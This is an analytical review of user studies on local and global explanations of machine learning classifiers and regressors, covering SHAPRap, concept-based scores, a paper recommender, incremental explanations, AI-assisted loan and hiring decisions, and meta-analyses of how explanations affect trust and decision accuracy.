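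The heart disease experiment also fits the proposal poorly, but in the opposite way. Its participants had a table of data and could not check the prediction, yet they still made more mistakes with the global explanation, partly because of the scoring.

People may also fail to check evidence that is easy to check. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that searching through text or images is tiring, and that tired people may look only at what the system has highlighted. They therefore recommend global explanations even for these tasks, so that users know what the system is likely to miss. For instance, a radiologist who knows that a program often overlooks small tumours has a reason to examine the rest of the scan. Explaining this takes one sentence, which is much less work for the reader than a page of curves.

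## Local and global explanations shown together

A radiologist who knows which tumours a program tends to miss has a global explanation of the program, while the highlights on a particular scan are a local explanation. Few researchers have tested whether showing both works better than showing either alone, though showing both seems sensible. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes 69 studies that used local explanations, four that used only global ones and nine that used both. Such tests are also hard to interpret, because people who get both kinds usually get more information than people who get one.

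### Checking one case against the general pattern

A global explanation can show whether a local one is typical. In the loan classifier, a plot of everyone's Shapley values would show the approved applicant that she should not generalise from the positive value of her existing loan.

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* (2021) presents SHAPRap, an interface that shows local and global explanations together. It explains a classifier's predictions of loan defaults with the same kind of shaded table that Chromik and colleagues used in their lending experiment, and adds box plots of the usual range of Shapley values for each feature value. If a Shapley value in the table lies far outside its usual range, an orange symbol warns readers not to treat it as typical.

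Sixteen people explored SHAPRap for 10 to 15 minutes, then predicted the classifier's output for six requests using the box plots. Six people did worse than random guessing would on average. Eleven said they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven did better than guessing. Since everyone had the complete interface, the study doesn't show whether local and global explanations together were better than either alone.

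### Scoring a concept for one image and for a class

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) included comparison groups. They explained image classifiers through concepts, which are qualities people can recognise, such as stripes. Attributions to single pixels are hard to generalise, because the pixels that show a zebra in one photograph may show grass in the next. A concept can apply to any photograph, so the same measure can explain one image or a whole class.

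The method has four steps:

1. It runs about 100 images that show the concept, and a similar number that don't, through the network and records the activations, which are the numbers the network computes at one of its layers.
2. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, v, represents the concept.
3. For a new image, it calculates how much of the output for a class, such as "zebra", comes from the concept's direction. This is the local score.
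4. It averages the local scores over many images of the class to get the global score.

The first two steps come from TCAV, a method from 2018. For the third, Schrouff and colleagues adapted integrated gradients:

ICS = (a − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇ᵥh(a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

ICS stands for integrated conceptual sensitivity. In the formula, a is the image's activations, a′ is the activations of a baseline such as a white image, h is the network's output for the class, and ∇ᵥh is the slope of that output in the concept's direction. If the baseline is the same image with some of the concept removed, the formula reduces to h(a) − h(a′), which is how much the output falls. Suppose that removing stripes lowers the zebra probability from 0.90 to 0.82 for a close-up and from 0.70 to 0.68 for a distant zebra. The local scores for "striped" are then 0.08 and 0.02, and their average is 0.05.

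TCAV's own global score is the share of images for which more of the concept would raise the output, however slightly, so it can make irrelevant concepts look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, whatever their colour, and TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers. ICS gave colour a score close to zero. Both methods can score only concepts for which someone has collected images.

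### Predicting what a network will call a zebra

Schrouff and colleagues then tested the explanations on 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. Each person saw 40 images and predicted whether a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object would classify each one as a zebra. Many images were borderline, such as one of a donkey-zebra cross. Everyone knew that the network recognised 92% of the zebras in a standard test set.

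One group got no explanation. A second saw charts of how much six concepts, including "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape", influenced the zebra output in general. A third saw both these global charts and the local scores for each image. Participants also said whether they themselves would call each image a zebra, and the researchers used these answers to decide where the network was right. They called a label disputed if fewer than 80% of people agreed on it.

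| Explanations | People | All images | Network right | Label disputed | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Global | 28 | 65% | 66% | 58% | 68% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 84% | 72% | 74% |

The figures are percentages of correct predictions. They are slightly inconsistent, since people without explanations can't have scored 69% overall if they scored 68% or less on every type of image. The error is presumably small, and the third group's advantage is large either way. That advantage was smallest, and not significant, on images the network got wrong, which is where a user would most need help.

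The global charts alone didn't help and may have done slight harm (p = 0.03, uncorrected). Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was a poor test of them. Knowing that stripes usually matter is little help in predicting whether the network will recognise a zebra with polka dots.

The local scores, however, nearly revealed the network's answer. When the network's output for "zebra" is low, the concepts have little to account for, so their scores tend to stay near zero. All the scores for the donkey cross were near zero, and the network did not classify it as a zebra. Participants also read in the instructions that positive scores made "zebra" more likely. They could therefore do well by answering "zebra" whenever several scores were clearly positive, without learning how the network works. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem in their forward test by withholding explanations of the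 cases people had to predict.

No group saw local scores alone, so the global charts may not have contributed to the 82%. Some people in the third group said they combined the two by giving more weight to a local score if its concept mattered globally. That strategy is sensible, but a local-only group was needed to test whether it improved predictions.

### Two kinds of explanation in a paper recommender

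Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, did include groups that saw only local or only global explanations. They used Semantic Sanity, a website that recommends computer science papers. A user picks a few papers, and the system learns to predict how relevant other papers are to that user.

Part of the system is an ordinary classifier. A neural network turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a linear support vector machine learns from the user's ratings to separate wanted papers from unwanted ones. The website ranks papers by score instead of applying a threshold. The bigger difference from an ordinary classifier is that there is no record of which recommendations are correct. Only the user can judge that, and her feedback changes the model.

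The explanations consist of words and two-word phrases. Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) describe in *LIMEADE* how the website generates them. Running LIME for every paper was too slow, so they trained one linear surrogate to imitate the recommender as a whole. The global explanation lists the terms with the largest weights in such a model. For the local explanation, each term's weight is multiplied by a measure of how characteristic the term is of the paper, and the two to four terms with the largest results are listed. Someone who had all the weights could in principle work out the local explanation from the paper's text. Adding it to the global one saves users effort but reveals little more about the recommender.

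In the exploratory study, 30 researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed of papers on a topic they had chosen. Fifteen used local and global explanations on separate occasions, and the other 15 had both together. Radensky and colleagues tested eight hypotheses. Six of them stated that the conditions would differ in how well they helped people to:

- understand past recommendations;
- anticipate future ones;
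- notice when the system misunderstood their interests;
- say how the system should improve;
- spot irrelevant papers it recommended;
- judge whether it was missing relevant ones.

The other two concerned how varied people wanted the local terms to be and how much feedback they gave.

People who saw both kinds of explanation agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should behave to be more relevant. Their ratings differed significantly from those for global explanations alone (p = 0.015) and local ones alone (p = 0.030), but neither result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. Seven questions about understanding the system, with three pairs of conditions each, make 21 comparisons, and we would expect about one of them to reach p < 0.05 by chance. The two results also aren't independent, because the same 15 people rated both local and global explanations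 alone. If the 15 who saw both kinds together happened to be more confident, both differences would appear.

People can also be confident about how to improve a system without being able to improve it. Lee and colleagues let 21 people give feedback on the terms a paper recommender used in its explanations. All 21 felt more in control than with a version that had no explanations, but in blind ratings they judged the papers it recommended afterwards to be no better.

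Nine of the 30 people in the exploratory study said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while only one mentioned not using the global explanation. The website's design may be partly responsible, since the global terms appeared in a sidebar but people had to click a button under each paper to see the local ones. People who had both kinds opened 2.7 local explanations on average, compared with 9.3 for people who had only local ones. Some people with both kinds may therefore have seen mostly the global explanation. Others used the two kinds for different purposes. One person found an author among the global terms and reduced that author's weight to get a less biased feed, and another used a local explanation to find out why a surprising paper had appeared.

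### The controlled study

Radensky and colleagues next recruited 30 researchers for a controlled study using ready-made feeds with known faults. The feed on misinformation in social media, for instance, favoured papers about coronavirus and missed other relevant ones. The team expected local explanations to be better for spotting irrelevant recommendations, global ones for spotting missed papers, and the two together for understanding how the system could improve.

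Participants judged whether each of six recommended papers was relevant (three were not) and rated their confidence. Then, in a simulation test, they ranked three new papers as they thought the system would. To answer correctly, they had to put the relevant paper last, because the system had missed it.

None of the three hypotheses was confirmed, including the one based on the exploratory result. The researchers suggest that people found it harder to say how a feed should improve when they hadn't chosen its topic. They also changed the wording of the question, which may have seemed to require technical knowledge. They had asked participants to explain the improvements to a software developer. The answers would have tested whether the confidence was justified, but the researchers discarded them because participants misunderstood the request.

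Seeing both kinds of explanation seemed to slow people down. On the misinformation feed, people who had both took longer to judge the six papers than people who had only global (p = 0.020) or only local explanations (p = 0.045). They also took longer than the global-only group to rank the new papers (p = 0.018). However, these comparisons were unplanned, each condition had only seven or eight people, and there was no similar difference on the other feed. A follow-up study didn't support the result either. The controlled study doesn't show that the combination is useless, because with groups this small it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

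### A general rule and its exceptions

Local and global explanations may be hard to combine because the reader has to work out how they relate. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) instead gave people a rule for typical cases and then told them what to change for the exceptions. Its model predicted house prices rather than classes, but the loan classifier can illustrate the idea. A low earner starts with 0.4 points and loses 0.2 for an existing loan. For a high earner, the starting score rises by 0.3 and the effect of the loan rises by 0.4, from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.2. The rule and these two changes give all four scores exactly.

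Bo and colleagues used four features of a house: its number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. A program split the houses at 2,500 square feet and fitted a linear formula to the model's predictions for the smaller, more typical ones. For larger houses, it added an adjustment Δw to each weight. In one example, each extra 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and a further $120,000 for a larger one. To find the weights, the program minimises:

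Σ(ỹ − ŷ)² + λΣ|Δw|

Here ŷ is the model's prediction and ỹ is the explanation's estimate of it. The second term pushes adjustments towards zero, so that people have fewer numbers to remember. The researchers compared this incremental explanation with three others:

| Explanation | What people saw | Average difference from the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One formula for all houses | $68,400 |
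| Subglobal | Two unrelated formulas, for smaller and larger houses | $48,500 |
| Incremental | One formula, with adjustments for larger houses | $53,800 |
| Local (LIME) | A new formula for each house | $32,400 |

Each of the 160 participants worked with one kind of explanation for 30 houses. For each house, they estimated the model's prediction without help, estimated again after seeing the explanation, and then saw the model's answer. At the end, they typed in the weights they remembered. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with formulas.

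People who had learned from the global formula were off by $270,100 on average when they estimated without help, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups together. Using one formula for every house was simple but apparently too inaccurate to be much use. For larger houses, people with incremental or subglobal explanations also did better than people with local ones. Bo and colleagues report this advantage as $104,600, although the averages they print beside it imply a larger gap.

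The memory test supported the incremental method less than the method's design would suggest. Recall of most of the weights didn't differ significantly between the groups. The exception was the starting amount in the formula, which people given incremental explanations remembered more accurately, by $456,000, than people given global or local ones. This comparison is a little unfair to the local group, who never saw a general formula and had to infer one.

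The subglobal explanation is the most informative comparison because it divided the houses in the same way as the incremental explanation. People who had it remembered the weights and predicted prices about as well as the incremental group, but were slower. The incremental and global groups took 46.8 seconds per estimate on average, and the subglobal and local groups took 55.7. The researchers seem to have grouped the conditions this way after seeing the results, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Dividing the cases helped people understand the model, and relating the second formula to the first seems mainly to have saved them time.

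### More information or a combination of scopes

An experiment with the loan classifier could overstate how much the combination helps. Suppose people know the approval threshold and see the approved applicant's score and Shapley chart. They are then asked whether the bank would have approved her without her existing loan, and whether a low earner would benefit from taking out a loan. Many would probably get the first question wrong.

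If users are also told the global explanation that an existing loan adds 0.2 to a high earner's score and subtracts 0.2 from a low earner's, they can answer both questions correctly. They therefore do better with both explanations than with the Shapley chart alone, but they would have done just as well with only the global one. A counterfactual, which is local, would also have answered the first question.

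A better experiment would test each explanation alone, both together, and pairs of local or global explanations that take about as long to read as the mixed pair. If all the groups with two explanations did equally well, the extra information would be the likely reason. If the group with the mixed pair did best on questions about both the explained case and new ones, that would be evidence for combining local and global explanations. Extra information doesn't guarantee a gain, since Xuan and colleagues' interviewees saw three local explanations side by side and still misread them.

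Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a design close to this one in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but with programs that drive a car or play Pacman, not classifiers. Participants had to work out what each program gave most weight to, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Half the groups saw situations in which the program's choice made a big difference to the outcome, which served as a global explanation. The other groups saw situations that the program often encountered. In each half, one group also got a local explanation, a bar chart of the rewards the program expected from its possible actions.

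The global explanation has a good control, because people without it still had a selection of situations to study. Seeing the important situations helped people in Pacman. The bar charts helped more, but people without them had less information, and the charts showed almost directly the priorities that participants had to identify. Adding the global explanation to the charts helped when the programs' priorities differed only slightly.

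Even in a fair comparison, people shown both local and global explanations could do better on average than people shown one kind, without any of them combining the two. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), people saw local and global images together, and some based their trust on the local images while others used only the global one. If people differ in which kind they understand, showing both would help more of them find one they can use. A study could test this by letting some people choose one kind, since they should then do about as well as people shown both.

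The way explanations are presented may also matter. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 people three explanations, two global and one based on Shapley values, either one after another or all together. Both conditions contained the same information, but each had only ten people, half of them novices, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

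## Deciding with a classifier's advice

People who predict a model's output only have to think about the model. A loan officer who gets advice from a model also has her own opinion of the applicant, and has to decide whether to trust that opinion or the advice. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Few experiments have directly compared how well local and global explanations do this, and one of the most direct comparisons has serious problems.

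### Reoffending and tree species

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, took three requirements for a useful explanation from earlier research:

- understanding: people should know more about the model after seeing the explanation;
- uncertainty awareness: people should be able to recognise when the model is unsure;
- trust calibration: people should trust the model when it is right and not when it is wrong.

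They compared four styles of explanation with a control condition that had none.

| Style | Scope | What people saw |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Global | How much the model relies on each feature in general |
| Feature contribution | Local | How much each feature counted for or against this prediction |
| Nearest neighbours | Local | Similar cases |
| Counterfactual | Local | A change to the case that would have changed the prediction |

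In one task, 782 people judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether the main trees in an area of forest were spruce or fir. Wang and Yin chose these tasks because people feel they know more about crime than about forests, as 83% of participants in a pilot study did. Everyone judged 32 cases, and the model's confidence was high for some and low for others. For each case, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then could revise their own. At the end, they answered questions that tested their understanding of the model and rated how well they thought they understood it.

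*Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that feature contribution met more of the three requirements than the other explanation styles on the reoffending task, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust calibration. On the forest task, many of the styles met none. Wang and Yin extended the work in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) and found that feature contribution kept its advantage on the familiar task regardless of the model's complexity.

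A global chart has a built-in disadvantage in helping users recognize uncertain predictions. The loan classifier narrowly rejects a high earner with no existing loan, but it rejects a low earner with an existing loan by a wide margin. A reader who knows the average score could tell which rejection was close by adding up each applicant's Shapley values. The global chart of average Shapley values is the same for both applicants, so readers can't use it to tell which predictions are uncertain unless they can work out the scores from it.

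The two charts differed in more than scope, because feature contribution shows the direction of an effect and feature importance doesn't. A global chart that shows the direction of effects, such as John-Mathews's points table, might have done better.

People's knowledge of the subject may explain the difference between the tasks. Someone who sees that a prediction of reoffending rests mostly on the defendant's age can ask whether that is a good reason, but few people could do the same for a prediction that rests on the slope of a hillside. However, Wang and Yin's two tasks differ in many other ways, and they didn't vary how much people knew about either. The forest experiment was also smaller, with an average of about 112 people per condition compared with 156, so it was somewhat more likely to miss a real benefit.

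### Loans and job applicants

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared local explanations with what they call model-centric ones, which summarise how the model works in general. They reanalysed data from two experiments they had described earlier that year, one on loans (*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*) and one on hiring (*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*). They report a total of 242 people, 146 from the loan study and 96 from the hiring study.

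In the loan study, a random forest of 100 decision trees advised participants on real loan applications. It was right about 83% of the time on test data. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without feedback and earned an extra 12p for each correct decision. With each application, they saw the model's prediction, its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and an explanation. The hiring study had a similar format, with ten decisions per person and a model that was right about 78.5% of the time.

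Cau and Spano first analysed 1,066 decisions in which the model's advice was right. They measured the odds of a correct decision, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A local explanation multiplied these odds by 1.46 (p = 0.030), and high confidence by 2.83 (p < 0.001). The table converts the researchers' coefficients into percentages of correct decisions.

| Model's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
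|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

Cau and Spano report that local explanations had a benefit of about 6%, but their coefficients imply a gain of 8 to 10 percentage points. Local explanations helped about as much when the model was confident as when it was unsure.

These figures are weaker evidence of good decisions than they seem, because when the advice on a yes/no decision is right, deciding correctly is the same as following it. The analysis therefore shows that people agreed with the model more often when it was confident or when they had a local explanation. An explanation that persuaded people to follow every recommendation would get a perfect score on this test.

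This is a serious problem in the loan study because of the cases it used. According to the journal version, the model was confident about four of the eight main applications and unsure about the other four. It was right about only two of the confident cases but three of the unsure ones. Someone who followed the confident advice and rejected the rest would have got three of the eight decisions right, while someone who followed all the advice would have got five. Yet across all eight applications, the odds that people followed the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high.

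The first part of the reanalysis covers only correct advice, and the second covers only wrong advice that the model gave with low confidence. This leaves out the two cases of wrong advice given with high confidence, where a persuasive explanation could do the most damage. The reanalysis therefore can't show whether local explanations improve decisions overall.

### When the model was wrong and unsure

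The second part of the reanalysis covers 133 decisions and measures over-reliance, which here means copying wrong advice. Cau and Spano report that the effect of scope depended on need for cognition (p = 0.041), a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Local explanations reduced over-reliance among people with low need for cognition and increased it among people with high need for cognition.

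The rates they give in the text don't follow from the coefficients in their table:

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Over-reliance stated in the text | Over-reliance implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Model-centric | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Local | 11% | 62% |
| High | Model-centric | 17% | 67% |
| High | Local | 24% | 80% |

The baseline in Cau and Spano's table is labelled "hiring", which suggests that their regression had an adjustment for the loan task that they didn't print. If we start from 28% instead of 81% and apply the printed coefficients, the other three rates come out at about 13%, 16% and 27%. These are close to the stated rates but don't match them exactly. The text therefore probably describes the loan task and the table the hiring task, though nothing in the paper confirms this. They also mention effect coding, a different way of turning the conditions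 into numbers, but that doesn't produce the stated rates either.

The discrepancy affects what a designer would conclude. If over-reliance is 28% at worst, people mostly ignore the model when its displayed confidence is low, and explanations can prevent only a few errors. If it is 81%, people copy most of the model's mistakes despite the low confidence, which is a much bigger problem than which of the two explanations to show.

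The pattern is the same in both columns, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is significant at the 5% level, but its odds ratio of 5.16 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 25. Neither effect is significant by itself. The reduction among people with low need for cognition has a p-value of 0.10, and the increase among people with high need for cognition has a p-value of about 0.2, by a rough calculation from the printed standard errors.

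Cau and Spano also describe their measure of need for cognition in three ways. In their methods they split people at the median, in their results they refer to a standardised score, and in the title of their table they write "binary NFC tails", which suggests they left out people with middling scores. Leaving people out might explain why there are only 133 decisions. Each choice would give a somewhat different p-value, and a p-value of 0.041 could easily rise above 0.05.

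They call the analysis confirmatory and say they specified their hypotheses in advance. However, they had already published results from both datasets. The hypothesis was also only that need for cognition would change the effect of scope, so the opposite pattern would have confirmed it equally well.

The result for loans also depends on a single application, the only one of the eight on which the model was both wrong and unsure. The model recommended accepting this application when it should have been rejected. Suppose the applicant's Shapley chart showed a poor credit history as a long bar against approval. Some readers would reject the application for that reason, but their decisions would be little evidence about Shapley charts in general. The researchers would need many such applications to separate the effect of an explanation's scope from the peculiarities of one applicant.

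### Neither task compared purely local with purely global

In the loan study, the "local" group saw a chart of Shapley values and the "model-centric" group saw an anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the model's output. But the program generated a new anchor for each application, so both explanations were about the prediction on the screen. An anchor has a somewhat wider scope than a Shapley chart because it also applies to other applicants who meet its conditions, but it doesn't summarise the model. Participants also saw the anchor's coverage and precision. The explanations differed mainly in format, since one was a chart with a bar for every feature and the other was a short table of conditions.

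The two formats can also lead readers to respond differently to a doubtful prediction. A Shapley chart shows what counts for and against the prediction, so it can give a reader reasons to disagree, which an anchor does not. A reader could also mistake an anchor's required precision of 95% for near-certainty that the advice is right, although precision only measures how consistently the model behaves. The loan officer may read that 95% of similar applicants get the same prediction, even though the model is wrong about many of them. If local explanations did reduce over-reliance for some people, this difference between the formats could be the reason.

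The hiring study had four conditions: a local explanation of the model, global statistics about the training data, a combination of local and global explanations of the model, and a hybrid that added data to explanations of the model. None gave only a global explanation of the model, although Cau and Spano describe one of the two conditions in their reanalysis that way. If they used the combined condition, they compared a local explanation alone with local and global explanations together. Participants had to request the explanations, so some decisions in each condition may have been made without one.

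There is also a problem with the number of people. The loan study had 192 people in its four explanation conditions, so two of these should contain about 96, not 146. The reanalysis includes 472 loan decisions with correct advice, and each person got correct advice five times, so these decisions came from about 94 people. The total was therefore probably closer to 190 than 242.

The full loan study had 288 people in six conditions: no advice, advice alone, and advice with similar cases, Shapley values, an anchor or counterfactuals. Cau and Spano had expected Shapley values to give the highest accuracy. In the original analysis, both Shapley values (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) were associated with better decisions, but neither met the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the conditions found no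 significant differences. In the preprint's abstract, Cau and Spano nevertheless describe counterfactuals as improving overall accuracy, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The hiring study found no significant differences in accuracy or over-reliance between its four kinds of explanation. People who asked for help were less confident, and Cau and Spano suggest that asking for help may lower confidence. It seems at least as likely that people asked for help because they were unsure.

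### Does need for cognition change who benefits?

Advice lets people avoid thinking, so people who enjoy thinking will probably use it differently. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises earlier research in which people with high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, made better decisions with AI support. They also benefited more from explanations given without a recommendation and from cognitive forcing, which is system design that makes people think before they accept advice. From these results, we would expect them to resist wrong advice better and not to be more persuaded by a local explanation of it.

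The individual studies are less consistent than this summary suggests, as Cau and Spano's own review shows:

- In 2019, Millecamp and colleagues had people put together music playlists with a recommender. Explanations made people with low need for cognition more confident and people with high need for cognition less confident. A follow-up in 2020 found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived explanations. In the first study people had to open the explanations, while in the second they were always visible.
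- In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues studied cognitive forcing in decisions about nutrition. People with high need for cognition generally did better, and those with low need for cognition found the task more demanding.
- In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina found that people with high need for cognition learned more about nutrition from explanations without recommendations.
- In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether need for cognition changed over-reliance in difficult mazes, with and without explanations, and found no evidence that it did.

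The hiring study is evidence against one way to reconcile these results, which is that need for cognition matters only when getting or using an explanation takes effort. People in that study had to request explanations, and need for cognition still made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. In the loan study, where the explanations were always visible, need for cognition had no effect on accuracy (p = 0.78) or on how difficult people found the decisions. People with high and low need for cognition both ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the information about the prediction last, although Cau and Spano had expected those with low need for cognition to consider the model's prediction and confidence more important than the explanation.

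This ranking is hard to reconcile with how strongly the model's confidence affected people's decisions. Perhaps they didn't realise how much the confidence influenced them, or they thought of the explanation as the reason for their decision and the confidence as a minor detail. Asking people is a poor way to find out which part of a display they used.

Cau and Spano interpret the reversal to mean that people who enjoy thinking study a local explanation more closely and talk themselves into accepting the wrong advice. They suggest that an interface could emphasise local explanations for people with low need for cognition, and withhold or reword them for others when the model is unsure. Their interpretation could be right, but the evidence doesn't yet justify designing a system around it. If the true interaction were half as large as their estimate, researchers would need about 1,000 decisions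 of this kind, instead of 133, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would also need to say beforehand which group they expected to benefit.

### Predicting grades with a readable model or an explained one

In an earlier experiment, Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020, *Are you sure?*) did compare advice with no explanation, with a local explanation and with a global explanation, but the task was regression, not classification. They asked 80 people to predict the final grades of students at two Portuguese schools on a scale from 0 to 20. For each of five students, participants saw 14 facts, such as weekly study time and past failures, and predicted a grade. They then got advice and could revise their prediction.

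One of the four groups of 20 people received a linear regression, which they could read directly because it showed which facts raised or lowered grades. The other three groups received the same random forest. One of them got no explanation, another got LIME's explanation for the student in question, and the third got LIME's explanations for three representative students. SP-LIME selected these three students, and the researchers used their explanations as a global explanation.

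To measure how much people relied on the advice, Burkart and colleagues calculated its weight:

weight of advice = (second prediction − first prediction) / (advice − first prediction)

Someone who first predicts a grade of 8, gets the advice 14 and changes the prediction to 11 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means copying it.

| Advice | Average error before advice | Average error after advice | Weight of advice |
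|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 6.48 | 5.12 | 0.59 |
| Random forest, no explanation | 6.32 | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Random forest, local explanation | 6.01 | 3.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forest, global explanation | 6.12 | 3.93 | 0.55 |

Advice improved predictions in every group. The group advised by the random forest without an explanation gave the advice significantly less weight than the other three groups gave theirs. Error and weight didn't differ significantly between local and global explanations. The weights were nearly the same, 0.56 for local and 0.55 for global, although Burkart and colleagues write in their conclusion that participants used local explanations more. Only the local explanation led to a significantly smaller error than no explanation (p = 0.038, one-sided test), but the global one came fairly close to significance (p = 0.091), so this isn't much of a reason to prefer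 local explanations.

The researchers' main conclusion, that people didn't rely more on a readable model than on a black box, is also too broad. People relied on the readable model more than on the random forest without explanations, but not clearly more than on the random forest with explanations.

The group that got advice from the linear regression made the largest errors after seeing it, but this isn't a fair test of readable models because the advice was worse. The linear regression's average error was 4.64 points, compared with 2.90 for the random forest, and the researchers told participants these figures. The other three groups got advice from the same model, so comparing them is fairer.

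Even with explanations, people made larger errors than the random forest did on average, so most would probably have done better by copying its advice. As with Lai and Tan's classifier, people could therefore improve by following the advice more, without understanding the model. Burkart and colleagues measured trust by the weight people gave to advice, and didn't test whether explanations helped people spot bad advice.

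The results may not carry over to classifiers, because people can partly follow advice about a grade without changing a yes/no decision. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a student will pass, and the pass mark is 10. Someone who raises their estimate from 8 to 9 after hearing that the student will get 14 has partly followed the advice, but would still predict a fail. A modest increase in the weight of advice could therefore leave most yes/no decisions unchanged.

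People in the global group saw explanations about three other students and had to work out what these implied for the student they were assessing. They still gave the advice as much weight as people who saw an explanation of the actual prediction. They may have learned something general about the model from the three examples, but they may also have found the advice more credible just because it came with an explanation. Lai and Tan's participants followed a classifier more often even when the highlighted words were random. A group with explanations of three students chosen at random, or with explanations that didn't match the model, would have helped to distinguish these two effects.

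## Whether explanations raise trust more than they improve decisions

Burkart and colleagues' results don't show whether explanations improve people's judgment or mainly make them more willing to accept advice. Several researchers have since pooled many experiments on trust or on decisions. On average, people seem to trust explainable systems somewhat more, but their decisions are hardly better than with unexplained advice. The two averages come from different sets of studies, so comparing them requires some care.

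### The pooled result for trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, and the scale they cite classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

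The narrow interval applies only to the average correlation. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on the reported estimate of between-study variation, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

It's also unclear how much of the correlation arises because explanations raise trust. Researchers can test this in an experiment by giving an explanation to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves. In a survey, people rate how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who likes the system will probably rate it highly on both, so the correlation would be positive even if everyone had seen the same explanation. Atf and Lewis give one average for all their studies. They also report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust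 with methods such as interviews and observation, which don't normally produce a correlation.

The average also doesn't distinguish deserved from undeserved trust. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in a model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. They worry that this may lead to over-reliance, but a model that correctly labels a false claim as false deserves to be trusted.

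### The pooled results for decisions

Three meta-analyses have pooled experiments on decisions:

- Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used nine articles on classification tasks.
- Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used 27 articles, some of which Schemmer and colleagues had also included.
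- Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, used 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations.

All three measure an effect as the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, which is how much performance typically varies from person to person. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

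| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Explained advice against no advice | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
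| Person with AI against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The first three rows show that advice helps, but they reveal little about explanations, because the people who got explanations also got advice. The fourth and fifth rows isolate the effect of the explanation. With a standard deviation of 10 points, explanations improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

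Schemmer and colleagues' comparison had only 999 participants, and its interval includes both a modest benefit and some harm. Haag had 7,706 participants and found a small, statistically significant benefit. But the benefit was larger in experiments with weaker methods. It was 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduces the average to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies were in the high-risk group, so the trend isn't firmly established, but it suggests that the true benefit is no larger than the overall average.

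An average effect near zero can include both gains and losses. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment with two tasks, predicting people's incomes and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. According to the figures Schemmer and colleagues collected, adding anchors to the advice raised accuracy on incomes from 70% to 73% but lowered it on reoffending from 63.9% to 60%. Each group had 50 people. The largest gain in their comparison came from an even smaller experiment on insulin doses, in which 15 people saw similar cases.

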